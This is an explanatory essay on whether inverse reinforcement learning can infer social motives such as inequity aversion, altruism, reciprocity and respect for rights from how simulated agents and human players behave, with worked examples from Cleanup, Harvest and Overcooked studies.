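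The penalty also recurs for as long as a gap lasts. If Ben never ate, Ana's single apple would bring her penalties of 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + …, or 6 in total before discounting, compared with 0.6 for a one-apple lead in a one-shot game. This may be why small weights can matter so much. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of only 0.05. In a dictator game, a β of 0.05 would suggest near indifference to being ahead, but with γλ at 0.9 the penalties add up to half an apple for every apple of lead.

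### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two simple video games. An apple gives a reward of 1 in both. Agents can also fine each other with a beam, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if the water supply is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and an agent has to leave the field to remove it, which earns no reward. Each agent does best by eating apples while others clean, but if none of them clean, the apples stop growing.

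Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An empty spot has a 5 percent chance per step of growing a new apple if at least three apples are nearby, a 0.5 percent chance if there is only one, and no chance if there are none. Agents that pick every apple in a patch therefore destroy it for the rest of the game.

Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead did much better, with two of the five consistently removing large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way for such an agent to reduce its penalty, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat. This guilt-like aversion worked only when most of the group had it, and agents without it could exploit those that did. Aversion to being behind, which is more like envy, didn't help in Cleanup, because an envious agent may fine a free-rider but the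 fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, the guilt-like aversion made only a small difference even when all five agents had it, but a single envy-like agent could keep the apples growing by fining agents that took too many. An example shows why it would do this even though each fine lowers its own reward. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only players, and Ana's α is 5 and her β is 0. If Ben's running total is one apple higher than hers, she loses 5 on that step and nearly as much on the next. Fining him takes 1 from her reward but puts him far behind her, so the penalty vanishes. However, the group lost a large share of its rewards to fines.

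Inequity aversion helped partly by making the games easier to learn. An agent that overharvests may not lose reward until much later, and trial and error is bad at linking actions to delayed consequences. The inequity penalty arrives right away, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared. They think the guilt-like penalty did little in Harvest because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes too quickly to give a clear signal.

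### Three games with buttons

Hughes and colleagues also built three two-player games that resemble dictator experiments. The players are in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button.

| Game | Starting apples | Effect of the button | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | The left player sends over every apple it hasn't eaten | Averse to being ahead |
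| Give | Twice as many in the left room | The left player adds apples to the right room at no cost to its own supply | Averse to being ahead |
| Take | Twice as many in the left room | The right player removes the left player's remaining apples | Averse to being behind |

The selfish agents didn't press the button in any of the games. These games are cleaner tests than Cleanup and Harvest because the agents have little to learn and can't invest in future rewards. In Dictate, pressing can only reduce the agent's own payoff, so an observer who saw an agent press could rule out plain self-interest.

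The observer still couldn't conclude that the agents were averse to inequity. An altruist would also press the button in Dictate and Give, and a spiteful agent would press it in Take. As with Kerschbamer's lists of choices, the observer would need to see how the same agent acts when it is ahead and when it is behind.

### What an observer could get wrong

Hughes and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could infer the motives, so what follows is inference from their results.

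A motive that is obvious in one game can be nearly invisible in another. An observer who saw the guilt-like agents only in Harvest would find them hard to distinguish from selfish ones, because they hadn't learned to act effectively on their motive. A learner that models them as Boltzmann-rational would interpret their failure to learn restraint as a lack of concern.

Punishment can look like aggression. The envy-like agent in Harvest gives up reward to take 50 from another player, as a spiteful agent would, although the result is that more apples survive. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) reports that selfish groups also fired the beam, so often early in training that their returns were negative, before they learned to stop. Whether an agent keeps fining players who have less than it does is a more useful clue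 than the number of fines, because a spiteful agent would have a reason to do this and an envious one wouldn't.

An observer who ignores the running totals will also misread the agents. In the table above, nobody eats at step 2 or step 4, and the apples and players could be in the same places. But Ana is ahead at step 2 and behind at step 4, so she might leave an apple alone the first time and grab it the second. If the observer's state includes only the map, this change in behavior looks like random error. The observer could add the running totals to the state, but would have to know everyone's past rewards and how quickly Ana lets them fade.

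Even an observer with the right state description would have to consider several possible reasons for cleaning. Inequity aversion is one. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) models people who play Cleanup as seeking a reputation, and McKee and colleagues' agents clean for a third reason.

### Social value orientation as a rival

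Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how a person would like rewards to be distributed between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle. If r is an agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others, the actual angle is

θ = arctan(r̄/r)

and the agent learns from

u = r − w·|θ* − θ|

where θ* is the angle it prefers and w is the strength of the preference. As in Hughes and colleagues' work, the rewards in the angle fade over time. An agent with a θ* of 0° wants everything for itself, one with 45° wants equal rewards, and one with 90° wants the others to have everything.

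In mixed groups, agents with higher preferred angles cleaned more in Cleanup. In a version of Harvest, they were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. An observer who saw only this behavior could easily attribute it to guilt-like inequity aversion.

Raising the stakes should distinguish the two motives. If every apple and fine were worth ten times as much, an inequity-averse agent's penalties would grow tenfold along with its rewards, so its best choices would stay the same. The penalty for deviating from a preferred angle wouldn't grow, because the angle depends only on the ratio between rewards. Earning 100 while the others average 50 gives the same angle as earning 10 while they average 5. The agent with a preferred angle would therefore become more selfish as the stakes rose.

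McKee and colleagues also found that an agent's role in a group can hide its motive. When all the agents in a population preferred 90°, most of them did the work and a few collected most of the rewards. Those few had the same generous preference as everyone else, but an observer would probably have called them selfish.

### Agents that judge others by their own rewards

All the agents described so far could read one another's rewards directly, which people can't do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) removed this access. Each agent learns which events bring it reward, watches what happens to the others, and estimates what it would have earned in their place. It then uses these estimates in an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion.

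Mohamed and colleagues found a flaw in the running total, which counts only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the water looks far behind one that has just eaten, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents given the true rewards stopped eating altogether. To fix this, Mohamed and colleagues add a look-ahead term for what the agent would expect to earn from the other's position.

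With five agents in Cleanup, the results per game were:

| Agents | Group's total reward | Poorest agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, given true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, with estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The look-ahead probably accounts for most of the improvement, because removing it roughly halved the total for the agents with estimates. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) similarly criticizes inequity-averse agents for looking backward.

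The method did worse in Harvest, where agents had trouble estimating rewards. Mohamed and colleagues say that the beam's large penalty dominated what the reward models learned. Seven inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards earned a combined 271, only slightly more than selfish agents' 211, and the poorest of the seven earned almost nothing. Benevolent agents, which gain when others do, earned a combined 416 with estimated rewards and 657 with true rewards, though one agent took about 560 of the 657.

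Inequity-averse agents given true rewards did worst in Harvest, with an average total of −1,935, although totals varied enormously between runs. A total that low is possible only if agents keep fining each other. In the 2018 version of the game, agents with the same kind of motive had preserved the apples. The two studies used different maps, group sizes and learning methods, so an observer can't assume that envy has the same effect even in two versions of one game.

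Restricting each agent's view to a small part of the map caused another failure. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead, but no memory, earned no reward. Their reward estimates were accurate, but the look-ahead gave wrong results for positions in unfamiliar parts of the map, so the agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

### Whose apple is worth more?

An agent can use its own values to estimate another's reward only if both value the same things equally. Mohamed and colleagues tested a case where this fails by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 to the rest. An agent using its own values can't detect this difference, but agents given the true rewards didn't compensate for it either. In every group, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they got about twice the reward. Mohamed and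 colleagues note that a stronger penalty for being ahead might have changed this.

Inequity aversion requires payoffs that can be compared across people, since the formula subtracts one person's payoff from another's. Suppose Ana and Ben share 30 apples, and each apple is worth 2 to her and 1 to him. If they take 15 each, they have the same number of apples but rewards of 30 and 15. If she takes 10 and he takes 20, both have a reward of 20. An observer who sees Ana take 15 can't tell whether she is being fair without knowing which quantity she compares.

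Inverse reinforcement learning can't determine how large one person's rewards are relative to another's. Amin and Singh compare rescaling a reward function to switching between dollars and cents, which shouldn't affect what the agent does. Rescaling is harmless for a single agent. But if a learner doubles all of Ben's rewards, its predictions for Ben stay the same while the gap between his rewards and Ana's, which Ana is supposed to care about, changes. The learner could set the scale by assuming that Ana and Ben are equally prone to error, but then it would treat a careless person as someone who wants things less.

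Ana's own choices may reveal her exchange rate. If she dislikes being ahead strongly enough, she will give Ben apples until she considers the two of them equal. Stopping at 10 for herself and 20 for him would suggest that she counts each of her apples double, but it might also mean that she thinks he deserves more because he did more of the work.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how inequity aversion can go wrong when payoffs aren't comparable. In a ten-agent version of Harvest, half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. An observer would be unlikely to infer from this that they cared about fairness. With a preferred angle of 45°, the low earners seemed to target the high earners with a beam that removes a player for 25 steps, since this narrowed the gap.

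Demir and colleagues address this by measuring each agent's running total against its own lowest and highest totals so far. They give the example of two prisoners, one of whom must serve five extra years for an earlier conviction whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves only those five years and the partner serves three. The partner looks better off in a raw comparison, but on the rescaled measure the betrayer has the best possible result and the partner the worst. With this change and two others, both high and low earners cooperated.

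Rescaling is a sensible way to detect who cooperated, but it removes the five extra years from the comparison, so someone who thinks those years are unfair would object. Designers have to decide what counts as equal, and they could reasonably disagree.

People disagree about this too. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had players bargain over chips that were worth more money to one player than to the other. The player whose chips are worth more can call an equal division of chips fair, while the other can insist on equal money. They found that offers generally reflected the definition of fairness that favored the player making the offer.

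### The missing inference test

An obvious next step would be to test whether an IRL algorithm can recover α and β from how these agents play. No published study appears to have done this.

In a similar study with human observers, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), participants learned the preferences of a "Teacher" in ultimatum games and made choices on the Teacher's behalf. A model in which they inferred the Teacher's preferences explained their learning better than one in which they learned the right response to each situation separately. Participants' own aversion to getting more than others also shifted toward the Teacher's.

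The closest work with IRL infers altruism rather than inequity aversion. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others. They report that observing agents in different groups makes it possible to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. But a fixed weight on others' welfare can't become negative when the agent falls behind, so a learner that used one couldn't represent inequity aversion.

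## Has inverse reinforcement learning separated concern for others from self-interest in experiments?

In simulations, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has separated agents' concern for others from their self-interest, provided that the concern is a fixed weight on the others' rewards. In an experiment with human players, IRL learned how much people shared but couldn't show why they shared.

The simulations come from Villin and Dimitrakakis, who write an agent's total reward as

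Rᵢ = rᵢ + [λᵢ/(n − 1)]·Σ rⱼ

Here n is the number of agents, rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and the sum totals the other n − 1 agents' own rewards. The weight λᵢ is how much agent i values the others' average reward relative to its own. An agent with a λ of 0 is selfish. At 1 it values the others' average reward as much as its own, and at −1 it values lowering their average as much as raising its own reward. The learner must infer both the agents' own rewards and their weights from their actions alone.

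Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's rewards and that an agent's weight stays the same regardless of which agents it is with. They also assume that all agents are equally prone to error, and that an agent's own reward depends only on the situation and its own action.

### Why a second partner helps

Suppose Ana and Ben make soup in the same kitchen, and Ana can pass Ben an onion. The onion is worth 4 to him. She passes it 73 percent of the time, so with a rationality parameter k of 1, passing is worth 1 more to her than not passing. Let p be what passing is worth to Ana apart from its effect on Ben, including the time it costs her and any pleasure she takes in it. Then

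p + 4λ = 1

Ana may enjoy passing onions and not care about Ben (p = 1, λ = 0), or she may dislike the interruption but care about him (p = −1, λ = 0.5). The learner can't tell which is true, however long it watches them.

Now Ana works with Carla, to whom an onion is worth 2. If Ana passes onions only because she enjoys it, she still does it 73 percent of the time. If her λ is 0.5, passing is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 to her, so she does it half the time. If the learner sees her pass the onion half the time, it has a second equation, p + 2λ = 0, and the only solution to both equations is λ = 0.5 and p = −1.

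The learner also has to estimate what an onion is worth to Ben and to Carla. It can't infer this for Ben from his choices with Ana alone, because he may care about Ana too. The learner therefore needs data on every agent in two different groups. With three people who work in pairs, the three possible pairings are enough.

The equations also depend on everyone being equally prone to error. If Ben and Carla are twice as error-prone as the learner assumes, it will estimate that the onion is worth 2 to Ben and 1 to Carla, and therefore that Ana's λ is 1, twice the true value.

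### The general proof

For games with many states, Villin and Dimitrakakis use a formula like the one from Cao and colleagues, with an extra term for the companions:

(1/k)·log P(a in s) = r(s, a) + λ·m(s) + γ·(average v of the next state) − v(s)

m(s) is the companions' average reward in state s, and v(s) is again the value of that state to Ana. If the learner changes λ, it must change something else to keep predicting the same behavior. The proof covers three possibilities.

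The learner could try to offset a change in λ·m(s) by changing the state values v. When it has seen only one group, it can change v in many ways, which is why potential shaping leaves the agents' own rewards undetermined even if the learner knows every λ. With two sufficiently different groups, it can only add the same constant to v in every state, which can't offset a change that varies from state to state.

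Changing Ana's own reward instead would not work, because that reward has to be the same with Ben as with Carla. The two groups would need different corrections, since m(s) differs between them.

Finally, it could change the companions' rewards, for example by halving them when it doubles λ. This would leave its predictions for Ana unchanged but make those for Ben and Carla wrong.

The groups are different enough if they satisfy a rank condition. For each of Ana's actions a, let Tₐ be the matrix of probabilities that she moves from one state to another when she takes that action with Ben, averaged over what he might do. Let T′ₐ be the same matrix for Carla. Form the block

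[ I − γTₐ , I − γT′ₐ ]

where I is the identity matrix, and stack the blocks for all of Ana's actions. If there are S states, the stacked matrix has 2S columns, and its rank, the number of independent columns, must be 2S − 1. The one missing dimension corresponds to the harmless constant. If Ben and Carla always behave in the same way, the two halves of the matrix are identical, the rank is only S, and seeing the second group adds nothing. A change of companion thus does the same job as a change of environment in Cao and colleagues' result.

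Villin and Dimitrakakis say that the condition is hard to check in practice, and that researchers can't always choose who interacts with whom. Their proof also takes for granted that the companions' own rewards vary. If Ben's and Carla's rewards never do, Ana can do nothing for them, so every value of λ fits her behavior equally well.

### How accurately the learner recovered the weights

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested several methods on randomly generated games with 512 states and five actions. Three of four agents played at a time, and the agents' weights ranged from −5 to 5. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group of three or divided among the four possible groups.

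Their main method first estimates the agents' policies, then searches for rewards under which those policies are close to Boltzmann-rational. A second method assumes the agents are exactly Boltzmann-rational and searches for the rewards directly. The errors below are squared errors, scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1.

| Method | Error in λ, one group | Error in λ, four groups |
|---|---|---|
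| Policies first, then rewards | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Rewards directly | 0.059 | 0.040 |

If a random guess is a random number between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 means missing the true weight by about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 means missing it by about 2.4. Two older methods, which could use only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

The direct method did well even with one group, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. It probably helped that the simulated agents chose in the way the method assumed, and that the learner's estimates of the agents' own rewards were limited to between 0 and 1. The true rewards were all exactly 0 or 1, so many of the shaped alternatives would have fallen outside that range.

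The direct method was less reliable in four-player games, where it performed worse as the number of recordings grew. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that larger datasets make the equilibrium harder to fit. In these games, inferring the weights from one group was extremely difficult, but using five of the fifteen possible groups helped substantially. The drawback of adding more groups was that it left fewer recordings of each.

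The results also depended on the learner's starting assumptions. When it started with almost no assumptions about the agents' own rewards, its estimates of those rewards were no better than random guesses. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the learner has the agents' exact policies.

### A kind partner in a hostile kitchen

The second test used a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which players prepare and deliver meals together. Three chefs worked in pairs. One got a reward for cooking soup, one for delivering it, and one for both. Their weights ranged from −0.25 (mildly hostile) to 0 (selfish).

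After inferring the chefs' rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner and chose its λ. If the learner had inferred the remaining chef's rewards correctly, a partner with a high λ should have made that chef better off.

With recordings of all three pairs, the AI partner helped or hindered the chef almost exactly as much as one given the true rewards. The error in the chef's results was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the same method used recordings of only one pair. With one of the older methods, raising the partner's λ didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

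For example, suppose a chef stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague. A learner that has observed only this pair may infer that the chef likes standing there. An AI that tries to be kind would then leave the chef room to stand there, even if the chef would rather deliver soup.

Observing all three pairs therefore has a practical benefit, but the test is stronger evidence about the chefs' own rewards than about their concern for others, because the experimenters supplied the AI partner's λ. The learner's error in the chefs' weights was 0.008 with all three pairs, compared with 0.076 with one. If random guesses again range from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 means the learner missed the true weight by about 0.26. That is slightly more than the full range of the chefs' weights, so the learner probably couldn't tell a mildly hostile chef from a selfish one.

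### When the weight isn't fixed

Inequity aversion and reciprocity violate the theorem's assumption of a fixed weight, because the weight changes with who is ahead or with how the other person has behaved. Villin and Dimitrakakis call this assumption a simplification and suggest letting the weight depend on past states and actions.

The onion example shows what can go wrong. Suppose passing an onion costs Ana 1 and she takes no pleasure in it. She is averse to inequity (α = 0.5, β = 0.4). She has more than Ben and less than Carla, and one onion won't change that. Passing to Ben is worth −0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 1 to her, and passing to Carla is worth −1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −2.5. Now suppose instead that Ana reciprocates, placing a weight of 0.5 on Ben because he helped her yesterday and 0 on Carla because she didn't.

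The table shows what a learner would infer about Ana if it assumed a fixed weight.

| Ana's actual motive | Value of passing to Ben | Value of passing to Carla | Inferred λ | Inferred p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys passing onions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed concern for others | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Inequity aversion | 1 | −2.5 | 1.75 | −6 |
| Reciprocity | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The first two rows are correct. The last two are wrong, even though they fit all the data the learner was given. The learner infers that Ana, who is inequity-averse, cares more about other people than about herself, and that she hates passing onions.

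Adding a third partner would reveal the mistake. Suppose Dan has less than Ana, and an onion is worth 3 to him. The learner predicts that passing him one is worth −6 + 1.75 × 3 = −0.75 to Ana, so she will do it 32 percent of the time. It is actually worth −0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 to her, and she does it 65 percent of the time. A real game has many more choices than this example, so two partners might be enough to reveal the mistake, but only if someone checks how well the model fits.

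The designer could instead add the gap between the players' scores to the state. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, an agent's own reward can depend on the state in any way, so Ana's dislike of the gap would count as part of her own reward. Her λ would then be 0, the value for a selfish agent, even though she shares. To find her concern for fairness, someone would have to look in her own reward for a penalty on the gap and check that shaping didn't produce it.

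### When people don't know what others want

Ana can act on her concern for Ben only if she has some idea of what he wants. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) drops the assumption that teammates know one another's rewards. In its model, each person starts with a list of things a teammate might want and updates the probability of each while watching the teammate act. The learner reconstructs these changing beliefs, then looks for rewards that explain each person's behavior given that person's beliefs.

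Wu and colleagues used a simulated search-and-rescue task with two players to test whether inverse reinforcement learning could separate concern for others from self-interest. The learner could recover the players' rewards, but the results depended heavily on the list of goals it started with. The inferred rewards were similar to the true ones when the list included goals close to the players' real goals, but the algorithm did not converge when the list included the opposite goals.

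So the learner no longer has to assume that Ana knows what Ben wants, but it has to guess which possibilities she is considering. If she keeps an onion because she wrongly thinks Ben has plenty, a learner that assumes she knows he has run out will mistake her error for indifference.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *MA-UITD* that in games where players' interests partly conflict, behavior doesn't determine a unique set of rewards without further assumptions. They therefore look for rewards compatible with the behavior and don't claim to have found the true ones. They applied their method to recordings of animals foraging together and found different reward patterns for leaders and followers. This is a reasonable way to describe behavior, but a compatible reward could still attribute an act of sharing to the wrong motive.

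### Human players in an unfair kitchen

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to human players. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to share more, and they wanted to know whether an AI could learn such a difference by observation.

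Participants played a simplified online version of *Overcooked* in which two chefs made onion soup on opposite sides of a divided kitchen. The chef on the left had onions close by, while the chef on the right had to walk much farther for them. The left chef could help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides, but this took time away from making soup. Each chef had a separate score.

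Each participant played three 60-second rounds, the first and third on the easier left side and the second on the right. The other chef was always a computer program, though the participants didn't know this. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. In the second round, a random half of the participants played with a program that put onions on the bridge for them. These participants shared about twice as much in the third round as they had in the first, while the other participants' sharing hardly changed.

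We can infer little about any particular person from the difference between the two groups. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports that race, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing.

### What the learner inferred

Oliveira and colleagues trained the learner on 2,958 first-round choices to use or share an onion the participant had picked up. Participants shared 476 of these onions. The learner fitted one reward function to the Latino participants' choices and another to the White participants'.

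The reward could depend on 18 numbers that described the kitchen. Most gave the chef's position and the direction the chef was facing. The others recorded whether onions were in the pot or on the bridge, and whether each chef was holding one. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one.

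Oliveira and colleagues then applied both reward functions to six new kitchen layouts, some of which made helping easier and some harder. In every layout, the reward function learned from Latino participants assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the one learned from White participants.

The published version includes an experiment called "Keep or Donate" that the preprint doesn't have. An AI agent starts with 5 units of money, and another agent starts with 2. Both have regular expenses, and the AI agent earns a much larger salary. At each step it can keep its money or donate one unit. Oliveira and colleagues reused the rewards from the kitchen by manually defining onions as an example of a resource. They also added a penalty for running out of money. The agent with the Latino rewards donated more often than the one with the White rewards.

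This shows that a learned reward can produce sensible behavior in a quite different task, which simply imitating kitchen moves couldn't do. But no people played "Keep or Donate", so we don't know whether the agents donated as the participants would have. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this with people, and say a mismatch would mean the AI had failed to capture the culture.

The reward in "Keep or Donate" also cannot represent a concern about inequality, because it depends only on whether each agent has any money. With the Latino rewards, the AI agent gets 1.27 per step when it has 50 units and the other agent has 1, and the same amount when both have 25. An inequity-averse person would care about the difference between these two distributions.

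### Motives the kitchen data couldn't separate

The published version uses the same training data and the same 18 numbers as the preprint. The training data contain only first-round choices, which participants made from the easier side. The 18 numbers don't include the difference in scores or whether the other chef had helped before.

Participants on the easier side could expect to be ahead, and altruism and inequity aversion lead to the same choices when a person is ahead. Choices from the harder side might have distinguished the two motives. Reciprocity couldn't have affected choices in the first round, because nobody had yet received help from the other chef.

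Some participants may simply have responded to the calls for help. The calls aren't among the 18 numbers, so the learner couldn't distinguish someone who answers requests from someone who wants the other chef to have onions. Others may have wanted to look helpful or hoped for a favor in return, since they thought they were playing with a person.

Plain self-interest is also hard to rule out. Participants received two dollars regardless of how many soups they made, so someone who cared only about money lost nothing by sharing. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might have been larger or smaller if sharing had cost money. They also didn't measure what participants believed or intended. The values of 0.27 and 0.08 therefore summarize how readily each group shared but don't identify the motive.

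A learner could have inferred more from the third round. Oliveira and colleagues had assigned help at random, so the later increase in sharing must have been an effect of receiving help. But a learner that used the same 18 numbers could not have accounted for why people in identical situations behaved differently. If those who had received help shared 0.3 onions per soup and the others 0.15, it would have predicted a rate in between for everyone.

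Adding one more number, for whether the participant had received help, would solve that problem, but it wouldn't prove that the motive was reciprocity. Participants who had received onions may have copied the other chef or learned how useful the bridge was. The experiment would need another group for whom onions appeared on the bridge by chance. If these participants shared just as much in the third round, gratitude to the other chef would be an unlikely explanation.

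### How people learn another person's sense of fairness

People can learn more than this about someone's concern for fairness, at least when the task makes it easy. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, participants responded to ultimatum offers for a "Teacher" and found out after each choice what the Teacher would have preferred. One kind of Teacher usually rejected offers that gave the Teacher less than the other player, and another kind also rejected offers that gave the Teacher more. The first experiment had 100 participants for each kind of Teacher.

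In a second experiment, participants got feedback on milder offers but not on the most unequal ones. Participants whose Teacher disliked being ahead still increasingly rejected offers of 90 cents for the Teacher and 10 for the proposer. They could not have learned this by memorizing the right answer for each offer, because they had received no feedback on those offers.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this. Suppose the Teacher rejects 70 cents when the proposer would keep 30. Accepting must then be worth less than nothing:

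70 − β·(70 − 30) < 0

so β is greater than 1.75. For an offer of 90 cents, accepting is worth 90 − 80β, which is below −50 for any such β. The Teacher should therefore reject that offer too.

A learner that kept β below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt do, could not have explained this Teacher's choices, which the participants learned without trouble. But a learner that allows every value of β needs more evidence to choose among them.

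These participants had advantages over the learner in the kitchen. They saw offers that put the Teacher ahead and others that put the Teacher behind, and they received the correct answer after most of their choices. The Teacher also had no reputation to protect and no future favors to gain.

Even so, the experiments don't show that participants inferred a dislike of inequality in particular. A Teacher who follows the rule "reject any unequal split" would give much the same feedback. In the best-fitting model, participants estimate the Teacher's α and β, but that model wasn't compared with any in which they infer a rule.

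### Values that go together

Related work starts with a list of named values and tries to learn how much weight an agent gives each one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn what each value means in practice from comparisons of how well different courses of action serve it. They then use IRL to infer an agent's weights from its behavior.

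One test simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people at all costs). Inverse reinforcement learning recovered their weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated 0.601 and 0.401 for an agent whose true weights were 0.6 and 0.4.

The other test used simulated drivers who chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network. They cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. These are the results for one driver:

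| Value | True weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.447 |

The inferred weights predicted this driver's routes perfectly, but they included a concern for sustainability that the driver didn't have. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also tend to use less fuel, so different weights on efficiency and sustainability can lead to the same routes. More data wouldn't have helped, because the learner already had the driver's exact policy. Another reason for the error is probably that the drivers always took the best route, whereas the firefighters sometimes made mistakes that the learner could use.

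Different concerns for other people also often favor the same action. In Oliveira and colleagues' kitchen, passing an onion helped the other chef, reduced an unfair disadvantage and answered a call for help. To separate these motives, an experimenter would have to create situations where they conflict, such as when a chef who is already ahead calls for help.

The method also excludes motives such as envy and spite, because the weights can't be negative and so no agent can want others to have less. It requires all agents to understand each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this isn't always realistic, since fairness can mean balanced give-and-take in one context and an equal division of work in another. Suppose Ana thinks everyone in the house should do the same amount of housework, and Ben thinks people should repay whatever others have done for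 them. A learner that applied a single definition of fairness to both would underestimate how much at least one of them cares about it.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to groups by sorting agents into clusters with similar weights. The tests again used simulated agents. All clusters share the same definition of each value, so the method might put Ana and Ben in different clusters because they define fairness differently, even if they care about it equally.

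## Can respect for rights be recognized in behavior?

We could write each motive in the last few sections as a weight on something, such as another person's payoff or the gap between two payoffs. Many philosophers deny that rights work this way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called rights side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever goal the action serves.

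Treating a right as a goal means trying to minimize violations of it. Pomona College's *Nozick on rights*, a set of class notes, illustrates the difference between goals and side constraints with a town sheriff who can execute one innocent person to save ten. A sheriff who wants as few innocent deaths as possible should execute the person, but one who treats the right to life as a side constraint must not. Further notes from Pomona College add that the constrained sheriff may save the ten if he can do so without violating anyone's rights, though he isn't required to.

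Essential Scholars (2022) explains that Nozick's constraints protect people's capacity to plan their lives and act on those plans, so nobody may use a person as a means to other people's ends. If the point of a right is to leave a decision to its holder, it makes sense that the holder can usually waive it. A surgeon may operate on a patient who agrees but not on one who refuses.

One can accept this account without accepting Nozick's view, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, that only a minimal state is legitimate. The strictness of the constraints is also debatable. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick himself left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe.

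### A wallet on a café table

Ana is alone in a café. A stranger has stepped outside to take a call, leaving a wallet with $60 in it on the next table. Ana could use the money, but she doesn't touch the wallet.

She may be afraid of getting caught. She may care about the owner, who would suffer more from losing the money than she would gain. If the two are equally well off, she may dislike getting ahead of him. Taking $60 would put her $120 ahead and give her a utility of 60 − 120β, which is negative if her β is above 0.5. She may want there to be as few thefts as possible. Or she may believe that the wallet is his and that she has no say over it.

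The table shows what Ana would do under each motive if one fact about the situation changed. It assumes that she makes no errors and that, under the second and third motives, she considers only this owner. In the fourth case, a gang has promised to call off five thefts if she takes the wallet, and she believes the promise.

| Ana's motive | Nobody could find out | Owner is fully compensated | Owner is far richer | Taking it prevents five thefts | Owner consents |
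|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Takes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Takes |
| Concern for his welfare | Leaves | Takes | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Inequity aversion | Leaves | Takes | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Wish for fewer thefts | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Takes | Takes |
| Respect for his right | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Takes |

If an insurer replaces the money, the owner loses nothing and Ana ends up only $60 ahead of him. Her utility is 60 − 60β, which is positive for any β below 1, so an inequity-averse Ana takes the wallet. If the owner instead consents to her taking it, his loss is no smaller, so an Ana who cares about his welfare still leaves it, unless she reads his consent as a sign that he can spare the money.

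Only a combination of columns isolates respect for the right. Suppose nobody could find out, an insurer will pay, the owner is rich, and the gang will keep its promise. Ana would then take the wallet under every motive except respect for his right. If she leaves it, the learner can repeat the scene with the owner consenting to her taking it. She would leave it again if she never touches other people's things out of habit, but would feel free to take it if she had left it out of respect for his right.

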